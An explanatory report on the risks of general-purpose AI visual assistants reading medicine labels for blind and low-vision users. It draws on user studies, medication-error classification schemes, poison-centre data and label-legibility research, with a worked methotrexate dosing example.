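# Setting task limits for AI assistants that read medicine labels and other text where one error can injure

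## An assistant that reads anything, including medicine bottles

A visual assistant is software, usually a phone app, that takes a photograph and describes what is in it. Blind and low-vision people are its most regular users. They point a phone at a letter, a tin or a street sign, the phone speaks a description, and they can ask about anything it left out. Some of these products are built for blind people, such as Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes app, and Microsoft's Seeing AI. Others are general chatbots that also accept photographs, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. "Assistant" here means either kind, as long as it answers questions about photographs in general and has no separate mode for medicines.

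The same assistant will read photographs of menus and medicine bottles, and nothing in its basic design distinguishes between them. An error in reading a menu may only lead to a disappointing lunch, but getting a single word wrong on a medicine bottle can put someone in hospital.

### From photograph to spoken answer

Companies rarely disclose how their products work, but Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an app modelled on Seeing AI and described it in full in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Twenty blind and low-vision people each used it for two weeks in late 2024. The user takes a photograph, and the app sends it to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a fixed instruction to describe the image in one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. The phone's screen reader speaks the description aloud. If the user then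 types or dictates a question, the app sends the model the photograph again with the whole conversation so far, and the model uses both to reply. Participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of the 551 recorded uses.

The assistant receives its earlier replies along with each new question, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later answers. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is therefore a weak test. An independent check has to come from outside the conversation, from a second source of the same fact that does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

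Earlier reading apps used optical character recognition, which finds the text in an image, isolates the shapes in it, matches them to characters and outputs the resulting string. Its errors tend to be obvious, such as a missing line or a run of nonsense, but they are common on medicine bottles. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reader, identified every word on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

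GPT-4o and its successors are vision-language models: AI models that take an image and text together and reply in text. The model converts the image into numbers and then composes an answer one fragment at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, given the image, the question and the words it has already produced, and it picks a likely one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

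P(answer | image, question) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | image, question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the fragment at step t. Nothing in this expression requires that a word in the answer also be on the label. With a sharp photograph, the image will usually settle the matter. When glare hides half a line, the model's general knowledge of how such sentences run can fill the gap. This is partly why these models cope with crumpled or curved text, and why they can answer "how often do I take this?" without reciting the entire label. (The contrast with older software is one of degree, since many character recognisers also lean on dictionaries.)

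The drawback is that a misreading, meaning any answer with a wrong, missing or invented item, comes as a clean sentence. One respondent to a survey by Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Those directions would be normal on another product's label, and the respondent caught the error only because topical medication isn't chewed. A model can also abstain, which means saying that it cannot read something instead of guessing. In the diary study, though, GPT-4o still gave confident answers when the text was unreadable. Models have improved considerably since 2024, but they still compose their answers in this way.

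### Who uses these assistants, and for what

Hanuschock and Silverman work at the American Foundation for the Blind, whose 2025 survey included 1,735 US adults with and without disabilities. Among the blind and low-vision respondents, 79% used AI to describe images or read text. Of those users, 93% used it to read text, 76% used it to identify details of objects, such as what is in a can, and 51% used it at least once a day. 21% reported that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the rates differ because blind users cannot check the answer by looking, and because some of them use the tool for more serious material, such as financial and medical papers. The 21% is self-reported and covers all kinds of harm, so it is not an estimate of injuries from medicines.

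These habits are recent. Be My Eyes launched Be My AI in March 2023. In a survey from that year, McDonnall, in *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use*, found that 46.9% of respondents who used Be My Eyes had tried the new feature. Only 2.6% preferred AI to a human helper outright, while 69.2% said it depended on the task. Be My Eyes (2026) reports more than a million blind or low-vision users and over ten million sighted volunteers, but those totals cover the whole app, including its live video calls.

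Nearly every user asks the assistant to read text, but these requests make up a modest share of use. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues sorted participants' diary entries by purpose and found that naming an object was the most common, at 21%, followed by reading text, numbers or graphics, at 14%. Two thirds of all entries came from homes. Medicines account for only a small part of the reading entries, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy or satisfaction could easily miss them. Participants did use the app to identify medications and confirm dosages. They also asked about allergens, mould on a piece of cheese and, in one case, a crossing light.

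People who are not blind can also struggle to read medicine labels. Many older people do not consider themselves visually impaired but cannot make out six-point type, and they tend to take more medicines than anyone else. Other people have labels in a language they cannot read. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, surveyed 106 people with visual impairments through an online panel. They found that 87% used or would use AI as a visual assistant, and that translating products for shopping or cooking was among the common purposes. A fully sighted traveller who needs a medicine label translated can check the digits in the answer against those on the box, but cannot tell whether the word after them means "daily" or "weekly". Many people might use AI to read labels. The American Foundation for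 the Blind cites a December 2025 YouGov survey in which 70% of US adults had used generative AI in the past year.

### One camera, one text box

The developer of an app that only reads medicine labels could assume that every photograph shows a medicine. The app could then require a barcode, reject blurred images or look up the drug in a database. The developer of a general assistant can't make that assumption. Be My Eyes' product page for Be My AI, *The next evolution of accessibility*, offers help "From reading labels to exploring new places", and users press the same button for all of these tasks.

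The assistant's work can be divided into subtasks, such as describing a room or reading the strength on a medicine label. A subtask is high-consequence if a single undetected error could cause serious injury. Users do not announce when they move from one subtask to another, and they may not notice the change themselves. For example, someone might ask what is on the bathroom shelf, then which bottle is the methotrexate, then how many tablets to take. The questions go from harmless to dangerous while the photograph, the app and the conversation stay the same.

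The other difficulty is that users may be unable to notice or correct a wrong answer. Detectability, the chance that the user notices an error before it causes harm, depends heavily on what the user already knows. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI, one of whom had caught a wrong measurement only through prior knowledge of the subject. People mostly ask about things they do not know, so they are least likely to have this protection when they need it. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 users of Be My AI and found that when its descriptions were wrong, they relied on spatial memory, sound, their own judgement or a human helper. Memory and hearing help with the layout of a room but are little help with a number on a label.

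One advantage of asking a relative to read a medicine bottle is that they can look again or admit that the print is smudged. Dey and colleagues found that AI was taking over many such requests, which users welcomed because they no longer had to keep asking family and friends. Participants still kept financial, medical and navigation questions for humans. This safeguard is sensible but incomplete because, as Dey and colleagues point out, it works only if people know beforehand which questions are dangerous.

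### A bottle of methotrexate

Suppose a pharmacy bottle is labeled "methotrexate 2.5 mg, take 4 tablets once a week". A user photographs it and asks how to take the tablets, and the assistant replies, "Take four tablets once a day."

The bottle is invented but ordinary. Doctors prescribe methotrexate, an old drug, in low weekly doses for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, and on other schedules for some cancers. The US prescribing information, FDA's *Methotrexate Tablets, for oral use* (2026), lists a 2.5 mg tablet and a weekly dose of 10 to 25 mg for psoriasis, so four tablets (10 mg) a week is a realistic instruction. It also has a boxed warning, the most prominent kind FDA uses, and its May 2026 revision reports that patients have died after mistakenly taking the tablets once daily.

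The dose on this bottle is 10 mg once a week, which becomes 70 mg a week if taken daily. Methotrexate interferes with how cells make DNA, so an overdose first harms tissues that renew quickly, such as bone marrow and the lining of the mouth and gut. The British medicines regulator's *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (MHRA, 2020) lists sepsis, kidney failure and aplastic anaemia among the events in fatal overdoses.

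Taking a weekly dose of methotrexate every day can cause harm within days. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* (London, Frasier and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68-year-old woman who took her weekly 15 mg every day for five days. She spent four days in hospital with mouth ulcers and blistering skin, and recovered. The paper also cites a study of 54 people who had made errors with oral methotrexate, none of whom developed organ damage below a cumulative dose of 37.5 mg. The woman passed that total on her third day and felt the first symptoms on her sixth. The user of the invented bottle, at 10 mg a day, would pass it on the fourth day. One study of 54 people does not establish a safe limit, but together with this case it suggests that symptoms can appear too late to be a good way of discovering the mistake.

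The example is useful because the assistant's answer is nearly right. The drug, the strength and the number of tablets all match the label, and the error, "once a day", is how people take most tablets. A patient who has been on the drug for years would notice it, but a new patient or a carer filling in for someone else might not. Regulators have added safeguards for such people, and the MHRA notice describes several: a warning on the pack, a space for writing the day of the week, a card to keep in the wallet, and the withdrawal of bottles and tubes over four years. Most of these are printed, so a blind patient may well use the same assistant to read them.

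People make this mistake without AI too. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed* reports that in December 2025 the British pharmacy regulator wrote to pharmacists after hearing of a label with the instruction to take methotrexate once daily. An assistant that transcribed that label perfectly would still have passed on a dangerous instruction, because the mistake was a dispensing error.

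### Three kinds of limit

A developer who worries about the methotrexate bottle can draw a task boundary, meaning any line between the subtasks that the assistant supports and those that it limits. There are three main ways to draw one:

- A usage restriction is a written rule or warning that tells users not to rely on the assistant for a subtask, while the assistant still performs it. Be My Eyes has one for medication.
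- With a task-specific refusal, the assistant declines one subtask, wholly or in part, and goes on helping with others. It might name the drug on the bottle and decline to give the dose.
- A verification prompt is a message that asks the user to check the answer before acting on it, for instance by calling the pharmacy.

Judging any of these requires separating use, which is asking the question, from reliance, which is acting on the answer without an independent check. Another respondent to the Hanuschock and Silverman survey had an AI tool read some tax forms, then went over the results with a human and found serious mistakes. The respondent had used the tool without relying on it, so the mistakes did no damage. The distinction also affects how to interpret the diary study. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had told participants not to make critical decisions based solely on the AI's information,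 but participants still asked about medicines and doses. The instruction did not prevent use, and it is harder to tell whether it prevented reliance, because a log of questions and answers does not record what someone then took. Participants also knew that researchers would see their entries, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The outcome depends on what the user does on meeting the boundary, and there are four possibilities. The user may comply and get a safe answer elsewhere, for example by phoning the pharmacist and hearing "once a week". The user may comply but go without the medicine, because it is Sunday night and nobody answers the phone. Missing one week's methotrexate is probably minor, but missing a dose of some other medicines is an emergency. The user may turn to a worse source, such as a weaker app with no limits or a half-memory of what the doctor recommended.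 Or the user may ignore the boundary and take the tablets as the assistant described. Ignoring a warning takes no effort, while getting past a refusal takes a little, perhaps a request to read out all the text in the picture.

The first three results are forms of displacement, meaning what a user does instead after a limit stops them. Only the first is clearly an improvement, and the comparison has to include cases where the assistant would have read the label correctly. If one user in ten asks a pharmacist after a refusal and the other nine guess, the refusal could well injure more people than it protects.

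A developer therefore needs to work out how to find the subtasks in a read-anything product where an error could do serious harm, preferably before someone is hurt. The developer also needs to know which limits change users' reliance on the assistant, and not just what it displays, and whether any of these limits works better than a check built into the system.

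## How medication errors are classified, and what the classes leave out

Hospitals and pharmacies have classified medication errors for decades, so a developer looking for the dangerous subtasks in a general assistant can start from existing schemes. In the United States the standard schemes come from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), which professional bodies, drug makers, regulators and others formed in 1995. The council defines a medication error as a preventable event that "may cause or lead to" harm to a patient or the wrong use of a medicine while a professional, a patient or a consumer has control of the medicine (Gallagher and Melnyk, 2020, *25 Years of Building Medication Safety*).

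This definition covers a blind person alone at home with a medicine bottle. Because it says "may cause", it also covers events that have hurt nobody, so an assistant's wrong answer can count as a medication error before anyone swallows a tablet.

### One misreading, nine possible grades

The council's best-known tool is an index with nine categories of severity (NCC MERP, 2022). It defines harm as pain or any impairment of the body or of physical, emotional or psychological function. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented methotrexate example, in which the assistant misreads "once a week" on the bottle's label as "once a day".

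| Category | Meaning | What happened with the methotrexate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | A tester gets the wrong answer before release |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The user doubts the answer and phones the pharmacist |
| C | Reached the patient without harm | The user takes one extra dose and feels fine |
| D | Reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | A doctor orders blood tests, which are normal |
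| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | Mouth ulcers, which a doctor treats |
| F | Temporary harm and a hospital stay | Four days in hospital, then recovery |
| G | Permanent harm | Lasting kidney damage |
| H | Intervention needed to keep the patient alive | Sepsis, and a ventilator |
| I | Death | Death |

(For E, F, G and I it is enough that the error may have contributed to the harm.)

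Every row starts from the same wrong answer. Its category, B or I, depends on whether the user had doubts, whether anyone at the pharmacy answered the phone, and how well the user's kidneys were working, none of which the developer controls. NCC MERP describes the index as a classification by "the severity of the outcome". That suits a hospital, which has patients to follow up. A developer testing an assistant before release has no outcomes to classify, so every misreading of a medicine label goes into category A, whether it concerns the number of vitamin tablets in a jar or how often to take methotrexate.

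Outcomes become known after release, but most are harmless and reveal little about the errors that caused them. US poison centres received reports of 361,402 unintentional medication errors in 2024, according to Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission*. Of these, 46 were fatal, or about one in 7,900. For diabetes drugs, *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* gives 157,623 errors outside health facilities over 22 years, of which 9.9% had a serious medical outcome. A developer who ranked subtasks by the harm reported so far could underrate one that had produced only category C errors, which reach the patient without causing harm, but would eventually produce a category I error, which may contribute to a death.

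Under category B of the index, the council notes that an "error of omission" does reach the patient. If an assistant declines to read a label and the user therefore skips a dose they needed, the result is at least a category C error. The index classifies harm from a missed dose the same way as harm from a wrong dose.

Even with the facts settled, reviewers do not always choose the same letter. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers invited users of a hospital reporting database to grade 27 written scenarios, with either the index alone or one of two step-by-step aids. They measured agreement with kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

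κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matching grades and pₑ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.61 with all nine categories and 0.74 after the researchers merged them into six. This is respectable, but these were people who worked with the index, all reading the same text. A complaint from an app user ("it told me the wrong dose and I felt ill") would give a reviewer much less to go on.

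### Grading what could have happened

The alternative is to grade an error by the harm it could plausibly have done. Some researchers have tried to adapt the index for this. *Simulated medication administration for vulnerable populations using scanning technology* used simulated patients, so nobody could be harmed. Teaching staff scored each error from 1 to 4 using categories A to D, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as high potential risk. Since category C means only that the error reached the patient, the score mostly measures whether an error got that far. An extra vitamin and an extra dose of methotrexate could both be scored as high risk.

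Other studies ask a panel of clinicians to grade how much harm an error could cause, though few record how the panel decided. It is hard to decide how bad a case to imagine, because almost any medicine could kill someone in some circumstances. If the panel always assumes the worst, every error gets the top grade. Subtask scores depend heavily on this choice.

A classification can also grade the medicine instead of the event. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit organisation that collects error reports, does this by publishing lists of high-alert medicines. Errors with these drugs may be no more common than with others, but they are much more likely to cause serious harm. ISMP (2024) refers to separate lists for acute care, long-term care and community settings, and the community list is the relevant one for an assistant. Its 2021 edition includes all insulins,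 opioids, anticoagulants such as warfarin, chemotherapy, drugs that suppress the immune system, sulfonylureas (a family of diabetes tablets that lower blood sugar), and children's liquid medicines that require measuring. ISMP marks a few drugs for special emphasis, including methotrexate for conditions other than cancer, which it says needs its own precautions.

This is much closer to what a developer needs, because it can be applied before anyone has made an error. It draws on error reports, published studies and practitioners' opinions, so it involves a good deal of judgement. It is worth checking against what actually sends people to hospital from home.

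### Errors at home

Nuguri and colleagues searched poison-centre records from 2000 to 2024 and counted 115,071 medication errors that happened outside health facilities and led to a hospital admission. Where the location was known, 96% happened in a residence. Of the patients, 39% went to critical care and 745 died. The annual rate nearly tripled, from 7.06 to 20.97 admissions per million people, and among people aged 70 and over it had reached 55.34 per million by 2024.

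Children under six were the exception, as their rate fell by 30.6% between 2011 and 2024. Nuguri and colleagues think several measures may have contributed, including a single standard concentration for children's liquid paracetamol, flow restrictors on bottles, standard dosing devices, better labels and education for carers. Some of these measures changed the product, so they would work even if parents read the label no more carefully than before.

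An earlier study, *Non–health care facility medication errors resulting in serious medical outcomes* (Hodges, Spiller and Casavant, 2018), used the same database for 2000 to 2012. It selected cases by medical outcome, whether or not the patient was admitted, so its totals overlap with the newer ones and cannot be added to them. KPBS (2017) reported that serious errors rose from 3,065 in 2000 to 6,855 in 2012, with 414 deaths over the period.

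The leading kinds of error were the same in both studies. Nuguri and colleagues found "other incorrect dose" in 23.6% of admissions, the wrong medicine in 16.7%, and a medicine taken twice by accident in 13.9%. AJMC gives the figures from Hodges and colleagues as 19.8%, 18.4% and 15.7%. A misread label could easily cause either of the first two errors but is an unlikely cause of the third, which usually happens because someone forgets they have already taken the medicine. In another 11.2% of admissions in the newer study, someone had taken another person's medicine, perhaps sometimes because they misread the name.

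Neither study shows how many of these errors began with a misread label, and both include sighted people who read their own labels. The studies are evidence about which errors injure people at home, but they don't show how many errors a good assistant would prevent or a bad one would add. They also undercount errors because nobody has to call a poison centre. In addition, the centres cannot fully verify what callers report.

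In the newer study, incorrect doses made up a larger share of deaths (30.6%) than of admissions, and wrong medicines a much smaller one (6.8%). This suggests that developers should worry about misread numbers at least as much as misread names. The evidence is fairly weak because the records do not show how much the error contributed to 311 of the 745 deaths.

The high-alert list includes some of the drugs behind these figures and omits others. Among diabetes drugs, it includes sulfonylureas and insulin, which had the highest rates of admission, but omits metformin, which accounted for 10 of the 17 deaths. The gap is wider for heart medicines, which caused more admissions than any other class (24.7%). *Non–Health Care Facility Cardiovascular Medication Errors in the United States* (Kamboj, Spiller and colleagues, 2017) reports 114 deaths from errors with these medicines between 2000 and 2012.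 The community list names neither cardiac glycosides, the family that includes digoxin, which were associated with 47.4% of these deaths, nor calcium antagonists, which were associated with 29.8%.

This does not make the list wrong, because ISMP is trying to capture only how dangerous an error with a drug is, while the number of deaths also depends on how many people take it. A developer has reason to care about both, because an assistant with a million users will read the labels on many bottles of common heart tablets. If it took special care only with drugs on the community list, that care would not have covered the drugs involved in about three quarters of the deaths that Kamboj and colleagues counted.

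### Type and cause

The council released a *Taxonomy of Medication Errors* in 1999 to record what went wrong, which a severity grade leaves out. It has eight parts: the patient, the event, the outcome, the product, the personnel involved, the type of error, its causes and the contributing factors. An analyst can use it to record that a nurse (personnel) gave ten times the dose (type) because two packs looked alike (cause). The council's definition also lists the points in the process where an error can start, from prescribing and labelling through dispensing to use. An assistant's misreading comes at the end of this process, after every professional check.

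The type of error is the part of the classification people use most. There were originally 14 types, including wrong drug, improper dose, wrong strength or concentration, wrong route, wrong time and dose omission, and they overlap heavily. *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports* (Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,861 reports from ten US hospitals that a pharmacist and safety analysts had sorted by hand. The reports were often too vague to distinguish wrong strength from wrong concentration, so the researchers merged the 14 types into eight. Even after merging, 65.1% of the reports set aside for testing belonged to two or more types.

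The taxonomy has no entry for wrong frequency, the error in the methotrexate example. Boxley and colleagues include it under improper dose. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* adapts the taxonomy and makes wrong frequency a separate type. The second approach is better for a developer. "Improper dose" describes what the patient took, which could result from misreading the strength, the number of tablets or the word "weekly". An assistant may read one of these parts of the label well and another badly.

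The taxonomy is weaker still on causes. In *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy* (2002), Brixey, Johnson and Zhang tried to apply it to 71 reports of user error with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. They could code a human cause in only 36 reports, always as "performance deficit", which doesn't explain why the error happened. They concluded that the taxonomy is not based on a theory of error. Pumps were a hard test for a scheme designed around medicines, but they are closely comparable to assistants because in both cases a device stands between the person and the drug, and blaming the user in a report can hide a fault in the device.

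The psychologist James Reason's theory sorts errors by whether the person did what they intended. A slip is a failure of attention, such as meaning to pick up one bottle and picking up the one next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting that you have taken the morning tablet and taking another. Both are failures to carry out a sound plan, whereas in a mistake the person does what they intended but the plan was wrong. Reason classed deliberate rule-breaking separately as a violation, which would include a user ignoring a usage restriction. The training provider PowerPak similarly divides medication errors into errors of planning, which means deciding on the drug and the dose, and errors of execution.

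A user who acts on an assistant's misreading has made a mistake in this sense, even though the assistant is at fault, because they correctly carry out a wrong plan. Many of the usual precautions at home are meant to prevent slips and lapses. Nuguri and colleagues, for example, recommend pill organisers and dose logs for older adults, which should help prevent double doses. But a pill organiser filled according to the wrong instruction will supply methotrexate every day, and the doses in the log will match the plan.

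### How a decimal point becomes a tenfold error

ISMP also publishes a list of abbreviations, symbols and ways of writing doses that people have misread with harmful or potentially harmful results. Most of the entries were a problem long before AI, and they show that a small misreading can cause harm. Two of them concern zeros. A reader who misses a faint decimal point will read "1.0 mg" as "10 mg" and ".5 mg" as "5 mg". Pharmacy Times (2004) describes cases of both errors. A pharmacy dispensed the antipsychotic Haldol at 5 mg instead of .5 mg, and the patient took several doses. Patients with prescriptions for 1.0 mg of Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, received 10 mg.

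Missing the decimal point in a number with k digits after it multiplies the dose by 10ᵏ, so 2.5 becomes 25, and 0.125 becomes 125, a thousand times the intended dose. ISMP recommends writing "1 mg" instead of "1.0 mg", which removes the decimal point, and "0.5 mg" instead of ".5 mg", which makes a missing point easier to notice because "05 mg" looks odd. Neither rule helps with a 2.5 mg methotrexate tablet, because its strength needs a decimal point and has no leading zero to show that the point is missing.

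The stray zero in "05 mg" is a clue meant for a human reader. A vision-language model could well drop it and read out "5 mg", and the user would never hear the zero.

Tenfold errors are dangerous partly because the result is often believable. Haloperidol (Haldol) tablets come in both 0.5 mg and 5 mg, and warfarin tablets in both 1 mg and 10 mg, so checking that the strength exists wouldn't reveal that one had been misread as the other. A thousandfold error is easier to catch, at least for someone who knows roughly what the drug's usual doses are. Professionals make tenfold errors too. *Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) covers five years of them at one children's hospital. Many children's doses depend on weight, so an abnormal number is harder to recognise.

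Reading a tablet's strength as too low can also cause an overdose, because the person takes more tablets to reach the prescribed dose. Suppose a clinic tells someone to take 5 mg of warfarin. If the assistant reads a bottle of 10 mg tablets as 1 mg, the person takes five tablets, or 50 mg, and risks a serious bleed. If it instead reads 1 mg tablets as 10 mg, the person takes half a tablet, or 0.5 mg, and has little protection against clots.

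Such errors are harder to notice with liquids. Most people would hesitate before taking ten tablets instead of one, but when 10 mL is drawn up instead of 1 mL, the only visible difference is a fuller syringe.

Other entries on the list change the dose by different amounts. "Propranolol20 mg", printed without a space, can look like 120 mg because the final l resembles a 1. "4U" of insulin, where U means units, can look like 40 or 44. "TIW" means three times a week, and someone who reads it as three times a day will take seven times the intended amount. ISMP Canada warns that misreading "µg" (micrograms) as "mg" causes a thousandfold overdose. ISMP's rules apply to spoken, electronic and paper communication, so an assistant's answers should arguably follow them too.

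### Matching misreadings to error types

The table below assumes that the user acts on the assistant's answer. An expired medicine is classed as a "deteriorated drug" error, which *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* defines to include drugs past their date. An omitted warning is harder to classify. Boxley and colleagues use "monitoring error" for unidentified interactions and allergies, which fits some warnings, but none of the eight types they use clearly fits a warning about driving. The last row is included for comparison, because an assistant that reads nothing can also lead to an error.

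| What the assistant does | Medicine example | Error type in the taxonomy | What the type leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong drug | Hydroxyzine (for itching) becomes hydralazine (for blood pressure) | Wrong drug | Whether the two drugs differ much in danger |
| Gives the wrong strength | Warfarin 10 mg becomes 1 mg | Wrong strength or concentration, often with improper dose | Which digit or decimal point was misread |
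| Gives the wrong frequency | Methotrexate once a week becomes once a day | Improper dose | That the drug, strength and tablet count were all correct |
| Gives the wrong expiry date | An adrenaline pen that expired in March 2026 becomes valid until March 2028 | Deteriorated drug | That the error may stay hidden until an emergency |
| Omits a warning | Ibuprofen, without the warning for people on blood thinners | Monitoring error | That everything the assistant did read out was accurate |
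| Invents text | A tube of topical medication gains an instruction to chew tablets | No type of its own; wrong route if the user swallows the contents | That the words were never on the label |
| Abstains or refuses | Insulin, and the user skips the injection | Dose omission | That the assistant misread nothing |

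## What makes a medicine label easy to misread

Once developers know which misreadings could injure someone, they need to work out which labels are likely to cause them. Optometrists, psychologists and pharmacists have studied this in people, mostly by giving volunteers labels that differ in one feature and recording how quickly and accurately they read them. These experiments show what the labels in people's homes look like and where even careful readers have trouble, but not how often an assistant will go wrong, because cameras and AI models have weaknesses of their own.

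### The pharmacy's name comes first

*Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* (Jeetu and Girish, 2010) summarises a study in which William Shrank and colleagues took identical prescriptions for four common drugs to six pharmacies in each of four US cities and examined 85 of the resulting labels. The pharmacy's name or logo, the safest item to misread, was the most prominent item on 84% of the labels, at an average of 13.6 point (a point is about 0.35 mm). The instructions averaged 9.3 point, the drug's name 8.9 and the warning stickers 6.5.

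Up to 25% of the containers had no warning or instruction sticker, and 6% of the labels omitted how often to take the medicine. If a user photographs one of those labels and asks how often to take it, the correct answer is that the label doesn't specify a frequency, but a model that composes likely sentences may supply one anyway. An assistant that reports no warnings may describe the label correctly and still mislead the user about the drug, since the stickers varied a good deal between pharmacies.

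The order of information matters because people often stop reading early. *A novel strategy to optimize critical information on over the counter labels* (Becker, Kashy and colleagues, 2023) notes that buyers of non-prescription medicines frequently rely on a small part of the label and never reach the panel of facts that US rules require. The problem is worse with a spoken description because a listener can't skim ahead for important information.

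### How small is too small

Latham, Waller and Schaitel (2011), in *Do best practice guidelines improve the legibility of pharmacy labels*, collected 24 British labels from six pharmacy chains and found that the median type size for the main directions was 9.5 point. The national guidelines recommend at least 12 point.

Whether 9.5 point is legible depends on the reader's eyesight, which optometrists often measure on a scale called logMAR. A score of 0 is normal vision, and someone who scores L needs letters 10ᴸ times as large. *ClereMed*, a pilot study of a screening tool for people who struggle with medicine labels, cites 3-point type as the limit for healthy vision. At the same reading distance, the smallest legible size is therefore roughly

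s = 3 × 10ᴸ points

Latham and colleagues simulated mild and moderate visual impairment in 20 people with normal sight, with average scores of 0.41 and 0.69. The formula puts the smallest readable print at about 8 points for mild impairment and 15 points for moderate impairment. The print on a typical label is between these sizes, so a person with mild impairment should barely be able to read it, and a person with moderate impairment should be unable to.

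With moderate simulated impairment, 20% of participants could read enough of a typical label to take the medicine properly, compared with 65% for a label that followed the guidelines and 80% for a large-print one. With mild impairment, the guideline label improved accurate reading speed by 58% and the large-print label roughly doubled it. The design made little difference when the same people read without simulated impairment, which may help explain why pharmacies have tolerated small type for so long.

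People with impaired vision may do better than these simulations suggest. Susan Leat's team at the University of Waterloo gave 71 people, many of them visually impaired, ordinary pharmacy labels and prototypes with larger type and a clearer layout. According to the university's *Recommended labelling improves readability of prescriptions*, participants read the prototypes three to eight seconds faster, and those with vision loss needed ten seconds longer for the ordinary labels. However, accuracy was between 75% and 100% and did not differ significantly between designs. People who have lived with poor sight for years have presumably learned to bring a label closer or read it more slowly, whereas Latham's volunteers were new to their simulated impairment.

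### Contrast, spacing, glare and curves

Even large type is hard to read if it barely stands out from the background. *The Elements of Text and Message Design* (2002), a review of research on legibility, describes a test in which people read 4.5-point black type on white more easily than 6-point yellow type on red. Some manufacturers of hospital ampoules, the small glass vials that hold injectable drugs, print directly on the glass or on a clear label. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) describes two studies in which staff identified the information faster and more accurately when the ampoule had a white label.

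Manufacturers sometimes press the expiry date into a carton or foil strip without ink, so the only contrast comes from shadows. Pons, Moraes and colleagues interviewed 6,255 medicine users in ten Brazilian cities for *Users’ preferences and perceptions of the comprehensibility and readability of medication labels* (2019), and about half found labels difficult to read. They showed some of these people simulated packs, and 98.6% preferred a date printed in black on the carton to an embossed one, while 98.1% preferred tablet strips with a white background to bare foil. These figures measure preferences, not how well people read each version.

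Wider text spacing also helps some readers. *Enhanced Text Spacing Improves Reading Performance in Individuals with Macular Disease* reports this for 24 people, with an average age of 81, with a disease that damages central vision. On a medicine label, a space also shows where the drug's name ends and its strength begins, which is harder to see in "Propranolol20 mg".

The evidence on glare is less direct. *ClereMed* notes that many older adults have difficulty reading in glare or dim light, and the Brazilian preference for white strips is partly due to their surface not being shiny.

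Most prescription bottles in the US are cylinders, so the reader sees only part of each line at once. *The Effect of Container Shape on Prescription Drug Label Readability* compared two sizes of cylinder with a box and a flat container. Adults with visual impairments took longer to read the labels on the cylinders, but container shape had no significant effect on the number of mistakes (p = 0.871). Of the participants, 78% preferred the flat container.

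As Leat also found, a worse label slowed people down but did not make them less accurate. Someone holding a bottle can turn it, tilt it away from the lamp or look again at a doubtful word. An assistant has to answer from the photographs it receives, and a blind user may not know that a line continues round the back of the bottle. A label that only slows a person down could therefore cause an assistant to make a mistake, so it would be unwise to dismiss curvature and glare just because human readers cope with them.

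### Capitals for similar names

Some drug names are hard to tell apart even on a perfect label. Cefuroxime and cefotaxime are different antibiotics whose names begin and end with the same letters. Tall man lettering capitalizes the part that differs, giving cefUROXime and cefOTAXime. The capitals are meant to draw the reader's eye to the distinguishing letters and give the two words different outlines. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommended the method in 2007, and the FDA and ISMP endorse it.

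Larmené-Beld and colleagues reviewed the evidence on tall man lettering and other ways of preventing mix-ups between labels. Of the 16 studies they found, 13 were done in laboratories and 11 concerned tall man lettering. In a typical experiment, participants search an array of drug packs for a target name or decide whether two names are the same. Participants made fewer errors with tall man letters in six of the seven experiments that compared error rates. When 20 lay people searched mock packs, for example, the error rate was 7.8% with lower-case names and 3% with tall man letters. In the seventh experiment, participants made more errors with tall man letters, but they made so few in either condition that there was little room for improvement.

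It isn't clear that the capitals themselves deserve the credit. One of the reviewed studies tested several kinds of emphasis on students:

| Way of printing the differing letters | Errors, engineering students | Errors, pharmacy students |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lower case | 24.2% | 9.8% |
| Tall man capitals | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Bold | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Bold tall man capitals | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Bold type alone worked better than capitals in both groups. A later meta-analysis, *Effects of Text Enhancement on Reduction of Look-Alike Drug Name Confusion*, found that capitals, red letters, bold and stronger contrast each reduced wrong selections but did not make people faster. Bold had the largest estimated effect on wrong selections.

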